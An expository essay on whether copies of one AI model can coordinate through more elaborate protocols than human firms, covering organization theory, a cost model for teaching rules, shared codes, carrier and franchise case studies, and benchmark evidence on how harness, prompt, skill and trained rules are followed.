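# Coordination protocols shared by many copies of one AI model

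## The claim that copying makes coordination cheap

A coordination protocol is a set of rules, fixed before the work starts, for who does what, who tells whom, and what happens when two workers' actions conflict or something fails. Suppose an insurer writes a 50-page protocol for handling storm claims. If 1,000 employees are to use it, each must read it, practise it and make some mistakes before following it reliably, and whenever one leaves, a replacement must learn it from the beginning. If the insurer runs 1,000 copies of an AI model instead, it can give the protocol to every copy at once. Several writers have concluded from differences like this that organizations made of copies could coordinate on a scale, and with an intricacy, that human organizations cannot reach.

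The difference arises because an AI model is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training produces and which determine how the model responds to text. An operator can run as many sessions from this file as the available computers allow. Each running session is a copy, or instance. All copies share the same weights, but each receives different text. The text a copy can take into account at one time is its context window. Companies count and price this text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. At 500 words to the page, the insurer's protocol is about 33,000 tokens long, and the simplest way to give it to a copy is to place it in the context window.

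To handle an insurance claim, the copy has to open the file, look up the storm, compare the damage with the policy and draft a letter. A copy that uses tools over many steps like this is an agent. It runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the agent its instructions and tools. The harness can also enforce rules, for example by blocking any payment above a set limit, whatever the agent writes.

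### What there is to coordinate

Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities, so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. In one of their examples, three workers in a workshop need the same machine. They can settle the dependency by going in order of arrival, keeping to time slots, letting a manager choose, or bidding for the machine.

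The organization theorist James D. Thompson sorted dependencies into kinds in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action* and matched each kind with a way of coordinating. Work is pooled when people contribute separately to a common result. Insurance claims handlers who each close their own files, for example, need little beyond standard rules, so that the same roof damage gets the same payment whoever handles the claim. AI agents can also pool their work. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) gives the example of drones that search different regions of a map, where somebody has to divide the territory, prevent double searches and combine the findings.

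Work is sequential when one step needs the output of another. The insurer cannot price a repair before an inspector has seen the house, so it needs a plan that puts the steps in order and gives them dates.

Work is reciprocal when each side needs something from the other, as when a product's designers and the engineers who will manufacture it keep changing their drawings in response to one another. Because nobody can list those changes ahead of time, the two sides coordinate by mutual adjustment, which means watching and responding to each other as the work goes on. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives a small example in which one AI agent announces that it will summarize the meeting notes, so another leaves them alone. *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination*, a study of development projects at makers of circuit boards and aircraft tubing, found that departments coordinated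 with each other through a mix of standards, schedules, mutual adaptation and teams, and that the mix typically changed over a project's life.

Thompson held that organizations arrange themselves to keep coordination costs down. According to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), a compilation of his claims, they first place reciprocally dependent positions together in small local groups, then do the same for positions linked in sequence, and only then group similar positions so that one standard can cover them. Thompson also held that a unit in a stable environment can rely on rules, while a unit facing large or unpredictable variation has to monitor its surroundings and plan responses.

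Copying makes standard rules and written plans very easy to distribute. It helps less with mutual adjustment, which happens during the work, one message at a time. A document handed out beforehand helps with that only to the extent that it settles how those exchanges should go.

### The claim in its holders' terms

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI that can do nearly anything a person can. He argues that because such a firm can spread the one-time cost of training over thousands of copies, it can give them an education that would not be worth the cost for a single employee, including close knowledge of every system the firm runs. The firm can also copy a whole team of complementary specialists once the team has proved itself, and set the copies to work on a thousand projects.

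Patel expects management to change even more than labor. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee some 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an AI executive could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and conduct every negotiation. Patel thinks this would remove the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue goals other than the firm's. He also expects copies to exchange their internal numerical representations directly instead of putting thoughts into words, which would result in "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." He borrows the essayist Gwern Branwen's point that a successful company can clone its culture only if it is made of software instead of people.

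Patel calls all of this speculation and is 25% confident that it roughly describes such firms. The argument about miscommunication is the furthest from present practice, since agents today mostly send each other ordinary text. Patel partly withdraws it in a note, where he suggests that firms may prefer to keep communication in discrete tokens because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into something useful. The amortization argument applies to any document that a firm can give to many copies, and it doesn't require agents to communicate in anything other than text.

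Versions of the argument are older than today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The owner could also try different ways of educating thousands or millions of copies, test them all, and build the next generation from the best. By exhaustively testing one saved version, the owner could learn the motives with which every copy of it would begin, and could then replace each copy before experience changed those motives. Shulman used the term superorganism for a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and thought that copies of saved, tested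 emulations could staff an entire bureaucracy, army or police force.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that copying would improve coordination much. In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He granted that copies of one intensely trained emulation would coordinate a bit better, but saw no reason to expect much more than that on larger scales. He added that the single version that does best across all tasks may be much worse at each of them than a specialist, and that there may be no easy way to merge what the specialists have learned back into one mind.

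Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of emulations ("ems") in which employers train one em for a job and then make many copies, which cuts the cost of training. They usually copy whole teams together. Em firms are larger than present ones, have more specific job roles and put more effort into coordination. This extra effort is consistent with cheaper coordination, since firms may respond to a lower price by attempting more and so spend more in total. Hanson assumed cheap emulations and applied standard economics, so these predictions show what the theory implies but are not evidence of what copies can do.

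The newest statement comes from economists and AI researchers. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, observe that copies of one model share weights, can pass on their complete working state and can pursue a common objective, while human colleagues lose information at every hand-off and have careers of their own to look after. Their model of the firm keeps competence, which is skill at the task, apart from coordination, which is the ability to work with others. In their worked example, output per worker first rises with the size of the firm, as members divide the labor, and then falls, as each member has more colleagues to attend to. It peaks at

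m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination ability. At c = 0.75 the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, at 0.99 it is 174, and at 1 or above there is no peak at all, so that a larger firm always produces more per worker. Greater competence raises output at every size and leaves the best size where it was.

Imas and colleagues chose the formula for illustration and call it somewhat ad hoc. They regard current models as fairly poor at coordinating and treat when AI might cross c = 1 as an empirical question. The formula is also limited as a way to judge protocols, because c combines shared norms, easy communication and aligned incentives. A high value could come from copies that follow intricate rules, or from copies that follow simple rules and seldom misunderstand each other.

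The size of firms is also a weak test of the claim. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents might cut coordination costs so far that a few large firms operate across many industries, which is close to what Patel expects. *The Headless Firm* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that a shared protocol can handle much of the coordination, but concludes that large integrated firms become optional. A protocol that lowers coordination costs helps both colleagues inside a firm and outsiders who trade with it, so the claim is compatible with either outcome.

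### Cheap training, shared aims and elaborate rules

These arguments combine several claims that can be true or false separately. The least controversial is that additional copies require little training, since each new copy doesn't have to be trained from scratch. This claim concerns training done before the copies begin work.

Another argument is that copies share the same goals, or at least act toward the same objective. If so, an organization of copies can save much of what human firms spend on bonuses, audits and supervision. Malone and Crowston noted that a programmer can usually control the incentives of a program module completely, whereas human motives are often extremely complex. But copies with the same goals still need to work out how to exchange information when their decisions depend on each other, a problem that economists study for people in team theory. They also need rules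 for sharing resources, just as three workers devoted to the same factory need a rule for sharing a machine.

This section is about a separate claim, that copies can follow more elaborate rules than people can while they work. Neither cheap training nor shared aims implies this. The insurer's 1,000 copies could all receive the protocol at almost no cost, and all try to settle every claim fairly, yet still misapply an exception on page 38 or open the same file at the same moment. Conversely, pilots from rival airlines follow intricate common procedures around a busy airport, even though their training is long and expensive and they have no common employer.

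Comparing the two kinds of organization requires a definition of "elaborate", and four measures cover most of what people mean by it. The figures for the insurer are invented.

| Measure | What to count | Storm-claims protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Separate instructions of the form "in this situation, do that" | 200 |
| Distinct roles | Sets of duties that only some agents have | 6 (intake, inspection, pricing, fraud review, payment, appeals) |
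| Dependent hand-offs | Points where one agent cannot start until another delivers | 4 on an ordinary claim |
| Tightness of timing | How early or late an action can come before the result suffers | About a day |

A protocol can score high on one measure and low on another. A tax code has thousands of rules and very loose timing, while a string quartet has four roles and tolerates timing errors of only a small fraction of a second. Evidence that agents can obey 500 rules is therefore weak evidence that they can manage 50 hand-offs. Parts of a protocol count only if the agents carry them out, with an error rate no higher than that of the human organization in the comparison. Software complicates the comparison. If a harness enforces 100 of a protocol's 200 rules, the agents no longer have to handle those 100 themselves, but a human firm can often buy software that does the same for its staff.

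Many tasks need very little coordination, and more elaborate coordination is not better in itself. Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, applied a test from computer science to 65 common business workflows. The test is whether new information can overturn a conclusion that an agent has already reached. If it can't, agents can work separately and still get a correct joint result. By this test, 48 of the workflows (74%) needed no coordination for correctness, though 9 of those needed their steps in the right order. The other 17 all involved dividing something finite, such as a budget or a number of staff, so one agent's use of it could invalidate another's plan.

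Ju then ran ten tasks with AI agents on three models. Agents working without coordination produced no valid result on any of the four tasks that divided a finite resource, while an orchestrating agent that assigned the work and reconciled conflicts restored most of the validity. The coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens. The 74% depends on how the work is divided, since three of ten workflows changed category when Ju divided them differently, and agents may also coordinate for speed or a consistent style, not only for correctness. Still, the result narrows the range of tasks where better coordination could help. An insurer gains little from an intricate protocol for claims that its agents can settle one by one, but might gain a lot from one for dividing 40 inspectors among 10,000 damaged houses.

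The main doubts about the claim concern what happens after the copying. Giving every copy the same protocol takes almost no effort, but using it takes time. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), organizations of AI agents spent 12% of their working time coordinating when they had one specialist and 30% when they had eight. Copies with the same protocol may also act differently, because each output is a sample from a probability distribution, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. They may also make the same mistake together, or meet a situation that the protocol's designers never foresaw.

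## What it costs to teach a protocol to people and to copies

Whether an organization should add another rule to its protocol depends on how much the rule improves each task and on what it costs to write, teach and use. A simple model keeps these costs apart. Suppose that N agents, who may be people or copies, each perform m tasks under a protocol, and let k be the protocol's complexity, counted here as its number of rules. Four quantities depend on k:

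- b(k) is the benefit of the protocol on each task.
- D(k) is the cost of designing the protocol, which the organization pays once.
- t(k) is the cost of teaching the protocol to one agent.
- r(k) is the running cost on each task, in time, tokens, attention and errors.

The protocol is then worth

N·m·b(k) − D(k) − N·t(k) − N·m·r(k).

Now suppose that the organization adds one more rule. Write b′ for the extra benefit per task that this rule brings, and D′, t′ and r′ for the extra costs. The organization gains N·m·b′ and pays D′ + N·t′ + N·m·r′. If each new rule helps less than the one before, while the costs of adding rules stay steady or rise, the organization should keep adding rules until the gain only just covers the cost. Dividing both sides by the number of tasks, N·m, gives the condition for the best complexity:

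b′ = D′/(N·m) + t′/m + r′.

The last rule worth adding is the one whose benefit per task equals its running cost plus its share of the design and teaching costs.

N divides only the design cost. Hiring more people spreads the cost of writing a protocol over more tasks, but each new employee also needs training, so growth doesn't lower the teaching cost per task. Only longer service lowers it, by raising m. A firm whose staff leave quickly should therefore use simpler rules than a firm whose staff stay, even if both are very large.

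With copies, t′ almost disappears. The design cost per task also falls if cheap copies let the organization take on more tasks, although a human organization with as many tasks would see the same reduction. The running cost remains, because every copy has to apply the rule on every task where it matters.

How much longer the best protocol becomes depends on how quickly the benefits of extra rules run out. Suppose that every rule costs the same, that a human firm does best with 200 rules, and that copying cuts the total cost of a rule by nine-tenths. The answer is very different under three assumed benefit curves, where a is a constant:

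| Benefit per task | Best number of rules for people | Best number at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| a·√k | 200 | 20,000 |
| a·ln k | 200 | 2,000 |
| a·(1 − e^(−k/50)) | 200 | 315 |

On the last curve, the first 200 rules bring 98% of the possible benefit, so making rules easier to teach hardly matters. Ju found that most of the tested business workflows needed no coordination for correctness, which suggests that adding coordination rules soon stops helping in much ordinary work. Measuring b for a particular task requires an experiment that compares teams with and without the written protocol.

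### An illustrative example

A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 claims staff who each settle 1,000 claims a year, or 10 million in all. Teaching one employee a new protocol takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, so teaching all of them costs $20 million. If 30% of the staff leave each year, training their 3,000 replacements costs another $6 million a year. At that rate, an employee stays for three and a third years on average and settles about 3,300 claims, so the teaching costs 60 cents per claim.

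A second insurer gives the same 10 million claims to copies. Its protocol is 100,000 tokens long, or about 150 pages, and a copy reads it for every claim, for a total of a trillion tokens a year. AI companies charge much less for repeated reading because they can keep the processed text in a cache and reuse it for later requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, against $8 for new input. At the cached price, one reading of the protocol costs 2 cents, and 10 million readings cost $200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $1.00 per million cached tokens, so the same readings would cost $1 million. Without a cache, the two bills would be $8 million and $10 million, more than the first insurer spends each year on training replacements.

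According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, cached text lasts five minutes if stored at 1.25 times the input price, or an hour at twice the input price. These short limits hardly affect an insurer that settles a claim about every three seconds. Storing the protocol again every hour would cost it about $14,000 a year.

The number of requests matters much more. The $200,000 figure is based on a copy settling each claim with a single request. An agent that opens a file, looks up a storm and drafts a letter usually sends a new request after each tool call. Each request includes the protocol, and the insurer pays for it every time. The bill reaches $6 million, the same as the human insurer's yearly training cost, at 30 requests per claim with Anthropic's price and at only six with OpenAI's.

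This comparison overstates the relative cost of the copies because it leaves out the running costs of human staff. If employees spend one minute per claim looking something up in the manual, that costs the insurer 83 cents per claim, or $8.3 million a year. With that included, the copies at Anthropic's price are cheaper up to about 70 requests per claim.

Following a protocol can also cost far more than reading it. If one rule requires an agent to write a 500-token note when it hands a claim to the next agent, the note costs 2 cents at Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens, as much as reading the whole protocol from the cache. If copies misapply a rule on one claim in a thousand and overpay by $1,000 each time, these errors cost an average of $1 per claim, or 50 times the cost of one reading.

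An employee studies the protocol once and remembers most of it, while a copy that starts with an empty context window has to read it again. In the terms of the model, the copy is like an employee who resigns after every claim, so m is 1 and the teaching cost becomes a running cost. The insurer could avoid the rereading by training the protocol into the model's weights, which it would pay for once, as it does for the design. That would save at most $200,000 a year if each claim takes one request, but up to $6 million if each takes 30. It would also free about a tenth of a million-token context window. But the insurer would have to pay for more training whenever it changed the rules.

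### The economics of shared codes

A large part of learning a protocol is learning its vocabulary. Claims staff need to know what the firm counts as "storm damage" before they can apply a rule about it. The economist Kenneth Arrow called such vocabularies codes in his 1974 book *The Limits of Organization*. A code lets members of an organization pass on information briefly. But people can absorb only so much, and the effort of learning a code is lost if the organization drops it. Early choices therefore tend to persist, and two equally efficient firms can end up with very different codes.

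Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A salesman meets clients who each have one of a finite set of problems, and tells an engineer which kind of problem it is. The two can learn at most K words. If there are more problems than words, some words have to cover several problems, and the engineer must then work out which of them the client has. This diagnosis costs d(n), which rises with n, the number of problems that the word covers. If the salesman uses word i with probability pᵢ, and it covers nᵢ problems, the expected cost per client is

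p₁·d(n₁) + p₂·d(n₂) + … + p_K·d(n_K),

and the best code is the one that makes this sum smallest.

Suppose an insurer's staff can learn only two words for storm claims, of which 80% are for hail, 10% for flooding and 10% for lightning. Diagnosing a claim costs $1 for each problem its word covers. If hail has its own word and the other two share one, the expected cost per claim is 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2 = $1.20. If hail and flooding share a word and lightning has its own, the expected cost is 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $1 = $1.90. Crémer and colleagues prove more generally that an efficient code has precise words for frequent events and vague words for rare ones.

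They then add a second salesman, who meets a different mix of clients but reports to the same engineer. In the model, a shared vocabulary always works better than separate dialects suited to each salesman's clients, because the engineer has to know every word in both dialects. Suppose there are six possible problems and the engineer can learn five words. If one salesman uses three words and the other uses two different ones, the engineer can't learn any more, and each word has to cover two or three problems. If everyone shares the same five words, four problems can have a word each and only two have to share one. Crémer and colleagues consider the result too strong. If learning more words took effort but was possible, the engineer would learn extra ones, and each salesman would keep some special terms.

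The same reasoning implies a limit on how much work one organization can usefully combine. Crémer and colleagues consider two services, each with a salesman and an engineer who can handle one client per period. Suppose a salesman gets no clients a quarter of the time, one client half the time and two clients a quarter of the time. Working separately, the services handle 1.5 clients per period on average. If a busy service can pass a client to an idle one, they handle 1.625, or 8% more. But to exchange clients they need a common code, which suits neither service's clients as well as its own code did. A common code is worth adopting when the gain from exchanging clients is large, when diagnosis takes little effort, or when the two services see similar problems. In intermediate cases, it can be better to keep both codes and hire a manager to translate.

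The limit of K words represents how many a person can learn, and copies can use many more. A glossary of 5,000 terms at 20 tokens each fits into 100,000 tokens, so an engineer's copy could know the codes of several departments. This weakens the case for a single compromise code and for managers who translate. In the model, replacing a limited vocabulary with a practically unlimited one helps most where problems are varied and hard to predict, so copies would gain most there. Copies can also adapt easily when the organization drops a code, since they can read a new glossary in their next session, but the organization's databases, forms and outside partners would still use the old code.

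A long glossary helps only if everyone attaches the same meaning to its words, which the model assumes. Crémer and colleagues describe a case from April 14, 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq, killing everyone aboard. Air Force pilots counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots did not. The Air Force pilots therefore expected no American helicopters in the zone, and the Army pilots did not think they were violating orders by being there. The two services also gave opposite meanings to the abbreviation for "area of responsibility". Giving all the pilots the same text would not have prevented this, because both services already used the same words. Copies of one AI model have an advantage because they start with the same learned associations, but different contexts can still lead them to read an ambiguous term differently.

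Evidence from companies fits the model but doesn't prove it. In 1994 Microsoft had 18 personnel databases, each with its own categories, and its chief operating officer recalled that managers' answers about staff numbers were, "to put it charitably, poetic". After Microsoft adopted common categories, managers could read each other's figures and make decisions faster. In a more demanding case, Northrop, Boeing, General Electric and a division of LTV designed the B-2 bomber together using one database with strict rules for describing parts, including definitions of 14 part families. The engineers could then work together directly, with less need for a single authority above them. Crémer and colleagues caution that the wider statistics on information technology and decentralization don't show that common codes caused the decentralization, and two case studies can't settle the question either.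 The B-2 code closely resembled the one Northrop already used, so the other firms probably had more to relearn.

### What happens when two codes meet

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) report a laboratory experiment showing that learning a code takes time. They gave pairs of students the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one student acted as manager, saw eight of the pictures in a particular order, and described them to the other student, the employee, who had to pick out the same eight in the same order. Both earned more money the faster they finished, and they swapped roles after each round.

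At first the descriptions were long. One pair used several sentences to describe a picture, mentioning three people, two computers, a pointing man and a woman with short blond hair. After some rounds they called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". The average round took 249 seconds at the start, 95 seconds in the tenth round and 48 seconds in the twentieth.

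Weber and Camerer then merged the pairs, in 11 sessions. A manager from one pair now directed both the old partner and an employee from the other pair for ten more rounds. The average time jumped to 130 seconds. It was 111 seconds over the first five rounds after the merger and 61 over the last five, compared with 52 in the five rounds before it. Even the old partners slowed down, to 114 seconds in the first merged round, because they had to wait while the manager explained pictures to the newcomer. Five control groups with three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so group size doesn't explain the delay.

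Before the merger, the students predicted that rounds would take an average of 69 seconds afterward, but the actual average was 86. They underestimated the time even though they had seen the full record of both pairs' times and could earn money for an accurate guess. They also tended to blame one another. The newcomers had rated their old managers' competence at an average of 6.7 on a nine-point scale, but rated their new managers' at 4.8.

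In the cost model, the fall from 249 to 48 seconds is mostly learning, while the remaining 48 seconds are a running cost. A new copy given a list of the 16 names could skip most of the learning but would still need time to pass on eight names and match them. Some of this saving would come from writing the code down, which people can also do. A few students asked for some minutes to talk before the merged rounds began, and a short list of names might have removed much of the delay. Two teams of copies that had each made up names during a long task would have the same difficulty as the students unless someone saved those names and gave them to both teams.

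The experiment isolates one drawback of merging, but its firms had only two or three members, their task was simple, and the merged groups recovered most of their speed within ten rounds. The merger also saved the wages of one of the four people. After accounting for that saving, Weber and Camerer found that the merged firm was less efficient than the separate firms for five rounds and more efficient from the sixth.

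### How far people get

Human organizations can run complex protocols even when they must keep teaching them to new people, as flight operations on aircraft carriers show. The effort of teaching people is therefore a weaker argument for copies than it would be if it limited organizations to simple protocols. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied US Navy carriers from aboard, in port and at sea, for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck, among fuel, weapons and running engines. Many crew members are about 20 years old. Nearly the whole crew changes every 40 months, which at a steady pace is 30% a year, the same rate as at the imaginary insurer. Half of the officers leave each year.

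Yet the crews rarely make a serious mistake. Cables stretched across the deck catch each landing jet, and sailors have to set each of the four engines that control the cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had recovered 250,000 aircraft, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced sailors estimated that crews across the entire fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years.

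The Navy maintains this reliability through almost continuous training. Sailors learn the basics at schools on shore. Before a deployment, the crew practices at sea during a period called a workup, handling single aircraft for weeks and then growing numbers of them for many more weeks. Everyone except the most junior sailors teaches others while learning a job, and Rochlin and colleagues compared the ship to "one gigantic school". Chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted specialists, carry know-how from ship to ship. When the Navy shortened one carrier's workup by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish its training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw greater risks to people and equipment.

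Carriers also devote many people's attention to checks on every landing. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may listen in while others set the engines that control the cables, ready to react to anything unusual. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and isn't punished for being wrong. Copies would use up tokens and time carrying out such checks.

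Written procedures contain only part of what the crew knows. Rochlin and colleagues found that the manuals recorded past errors and described single tasks in detail, but did not explain how to make the whole ship work smoothly. Probably no one in the Navy knew all the tasks and how they fitted together. Even carriers of the same class differed in equipment and habits. On the *Carl Vinson*, the original plan for a computer system called ZOG required someone to enter almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, which Rochlin and colleagues judged nearly impossible without a large special effort. The obstacle was D, the cost of producing a complete protocol. Copying does not remove this cost, because an operator would have to discover what belongs in the protocol before distributing it to any number of copies.

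Constant teaching may have benefits that copying would lose. Rochlin and colleagues thought that turnover helped the Navy, because new officers questioned established procedures and carried improvements between ships, while old chiefs defended what had worked. Copies that receive a finished document have no such routine occasion to question it. When teaching takes a lot of work, an organization also has a reason to remove useless steps. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an anecdote about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain until a First World War veteran recognized it as holding the horses. When teaching takes almost no work, such steps can pile up, and the organization keeps spending time on them.

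Rochlin and colleagues called their conclusions about carriers preliminary. They had followed two carriers closely and watched the first sea trials of a third. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies examined subunits, which may not represent the whole organization, since a carrier also has to navigate, manage its supplies, and house and feed thousands of people. The Navy is also willing to spend far more on training than most employers. Still, its flight decks combine many specialized roles, many hand-offs and very tight timing. A test of whether copies can sustain more elaborate coordination than people should therefore compare them with organizations like these, not with an ordinary office.

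Franchise chains spread the cost of design in a way that looks more like copying. A chain works out how to run one kind of shop, then repeats the method at hundreds or thousands of sites. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, counted more than 60 industries with companies that do this. They argued that a chain must create and refine its business model before it can hold the model steady and repeat it on a large scale, contrary to the common view that such companies merely exploit a simple formula.

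The chain tries to find its "Arrow core", a reference to Arrow's work on information as something a firm can reuse without using it up. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) defines the core as the full and correct specification of the features worth repeating, together with the settings where they work best. Nobody can write this down in advance, so the chain has to learn from experience which details matter, and the template it repeats is only an approximation. An insurer that wants to give one protocol to thousands of copies has the same problem, although it could test many versions quickly by running them side by side on past claims.

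Closely copying a proven template seems to reduce the risk of failure. Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, studied a US chain that sells business services, office supplies and photocopying. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* reports that they examined nearly 2,500 outlets and that the further an outlet departed from the recommended product mix, the more likely it was to fail. The analysis controlled for each outlet's size, past growth, ownership and nearby competitors, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that outlets changed their products only because they were already in trouble.

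A franchise reduces the design cost per outlet but not the teaching cost, because the chain still has to train every new owner. Its outlets also do what Thompson called pooled work, so they need little from each other. A photocopying shop in Ohio doesn't have to wait for one in Texas to finish a job, and the chain can add a thousand shops without adding any hand-offs between them.

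## How a protocol is installed in a copy and how reliably it is followed

An insurer that runs copies of an AI model can install its storm-claims protocol in four ways. Programmers can write a rule into the harness. Claims managers can put it in the prompt, the text that every copy receives at the start of a session, or in a file that a copy opens only when it needs it. A developer can also train the rule into the model's weights. These methods differ in what they cost, how much they can hold, how easily the insurer can change a rule, and whether a copy can break it.

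### Rules enforced by the harness

Suppose customers must confirm a claim before the insurer files it. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents in customer service, enforces a rule like this in code. The agent can draft a filing but has no tool for submitting it. The harness submits the draft only after a simulated customer has confirmed it, and only if the important fields match what the customer confirmed. An agent that forgets the rule still can't file an unconfirmed claim, unless the code has a bug or the agent finds another way into the system.

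Programmers have to write and test code for a rule that the harness enforces, but the rule takes up no space in the prompt, and the harness can enforce a thousand rules as reliably as one. When a programmer changes the code, the new rule applies to every copy from its next action.

Code can enforce only rules that a program can check, such as the order of two actions or the size of a payment. The agents in *CXBench* also had to avoid misleading promises, and checking for those requires judging what a sentence implies. In 466 runs, an agent reached the right result but broke a rule. The coded checks missed 329 of these runs (71%), which were flagged only by a second AI model acting as judge.

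But many rules are easy to code. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents in banks, libraries and other services, states each rule twice, in plain language for the agent and in code as the answer key. One rule is that a transfer must not exceed the available balance. An organization that can code such a rule doesn't have to rely on its copies to remember the plain-language version.

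### Rules in the prompt

Anyone who can write can add a rule to a prompt, and every session that starts afterward will include it. The insurer then pays for the copy to read the rule with each request. Space is rarely a problem, since a protocol of 33,000 tokens fills about 3% of a million-token context window. But a rule in the prompt only makes the right action more likely, and a copy can still break it. In *AgentOrca*, agents did worse when the rules were complicated or when customers tried to talk them into a forbidden action. The pass rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, fell as low as 25% in healthcare.

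A copy also follows the rules in its prompt less reliably as a session gets longer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several tests of this. In conversations of 50 turns, compliance with a single rule fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and compliance with several rules at once by more than 38%. In another test, which spread up to six rules over a conversation, repeating them all at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points, so part of the difficulty was finding the rules among everything else in the context window. A harness can repeat them automatically, though the copy then has more text to read.

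### Instruction files and skills

Software projects often include a file named AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to work on the project. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how they load such files. One of them, Mistral Vibe, receives the main file at the start and a folder's own file only when it reads something in that folder. Agents similarly load a skill, which is a package of instructions for one kind of task, only when that task comes up. If the insurer puts its rules for flood appeals into a skill, copies that settle hail claims don't have to read them.

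A library of skills can be far larger than a context window, but a copy then has to find the right skill. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports tests of a search method that compares numerical representations of texts. Among 100 randomly chosen skills, it ranked the right one first 84% of the time. Among 100 skills on similar subjects, it did so only 53% of the time, and the right skill was missing from the top five in about 22% of searches. An insurer's skills would probably resemble each other closely. A copy can also load the right skill and disobey it, as it can any other text.

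Editing a file is easy, but old versions can stay in use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a group of agents whose copy of the skill catalog became outdated. The solution was a file with a digital fingerprint, which the software checks whenever it reloads the catalog.

Instruction files haven't clearly made agents better at programming. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the files well, and so tested their work and explored the project more thoroughly, but did not perform significantly better. Extra testing uses tokens, so such a file can make each task use more tokens without making success more likely. The evidence on token use is mixed, though. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions a study of OpenAI's Codex agents that found the files saved time and tokens, but criticizes it for not controlling for how the files reached the agents.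 *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists both *Evaluating AGENTS.md* and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* under null or conflicting results.

Skills have done better on a wider range of work. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected for quality, and used programs to check the results. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, the skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. The gain was 52 percentage points in healthcare and 42 in manufacturing, but only 4.5 in software engineering. One likely reason is that models' training already covers a great deal of programming, which would also help explain the weak results for AGENTS.md. A file has more to add when it contains information that training could not have covered, such as an insurer's private rules for storm claims.

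*Skill Coverage* (2026), which examined 202 skills from the same benchmark, points out that an agent can complete a task while carrying out only some of the behavior that a skill describes. A higher pass rate therefore doesn't mean that agents followed the whole skill. Skipping a step may be harmless if the skill is a set of tips, but in a coordination protocol another agent may be waiting for that step.

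### Rules trained into the weights

To train a rule into a model, a developer either collects examples of correct behavior or scores the model's attempts at tasks, then adjusts the weights to make correct behavior more likely. Models learned to follow written instructions through this kind of training. Kutomanov recounts that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained on human demonstrations and ratings, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

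A copy does not have to read a rule that was trained into it. There is no fixed limit on how many rules training can instill, but nobody can check for a particular rule by looking it up in the weights. Each revision requires more training and then more testing, because training that changes one habit can change others. A copy can still break a trained rule, since training changes only the probabilities of its actions. Training therefore suits rules that apply to nearly every task and seldom change. The insurer might train its copies in how to write to customers, but keep this season's payment limits in the harness, where it can change them in minutes.

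### How compliance falls as rules multiply

If a protocol relies on the copy to follow its rules, its useful length depends on how many rules the copy can follow at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 exact words. Each word is one instruction, and a program counts how many of them appear.

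When given 500 instructions, each to include a particular word, the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words. The strongest models were almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, while the accuracy of others fell steadily or dropped sharply early on. Most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models missed those late in the list more often than those at the start. At higher counts this difference shrank because they missed instructions throughout the list.

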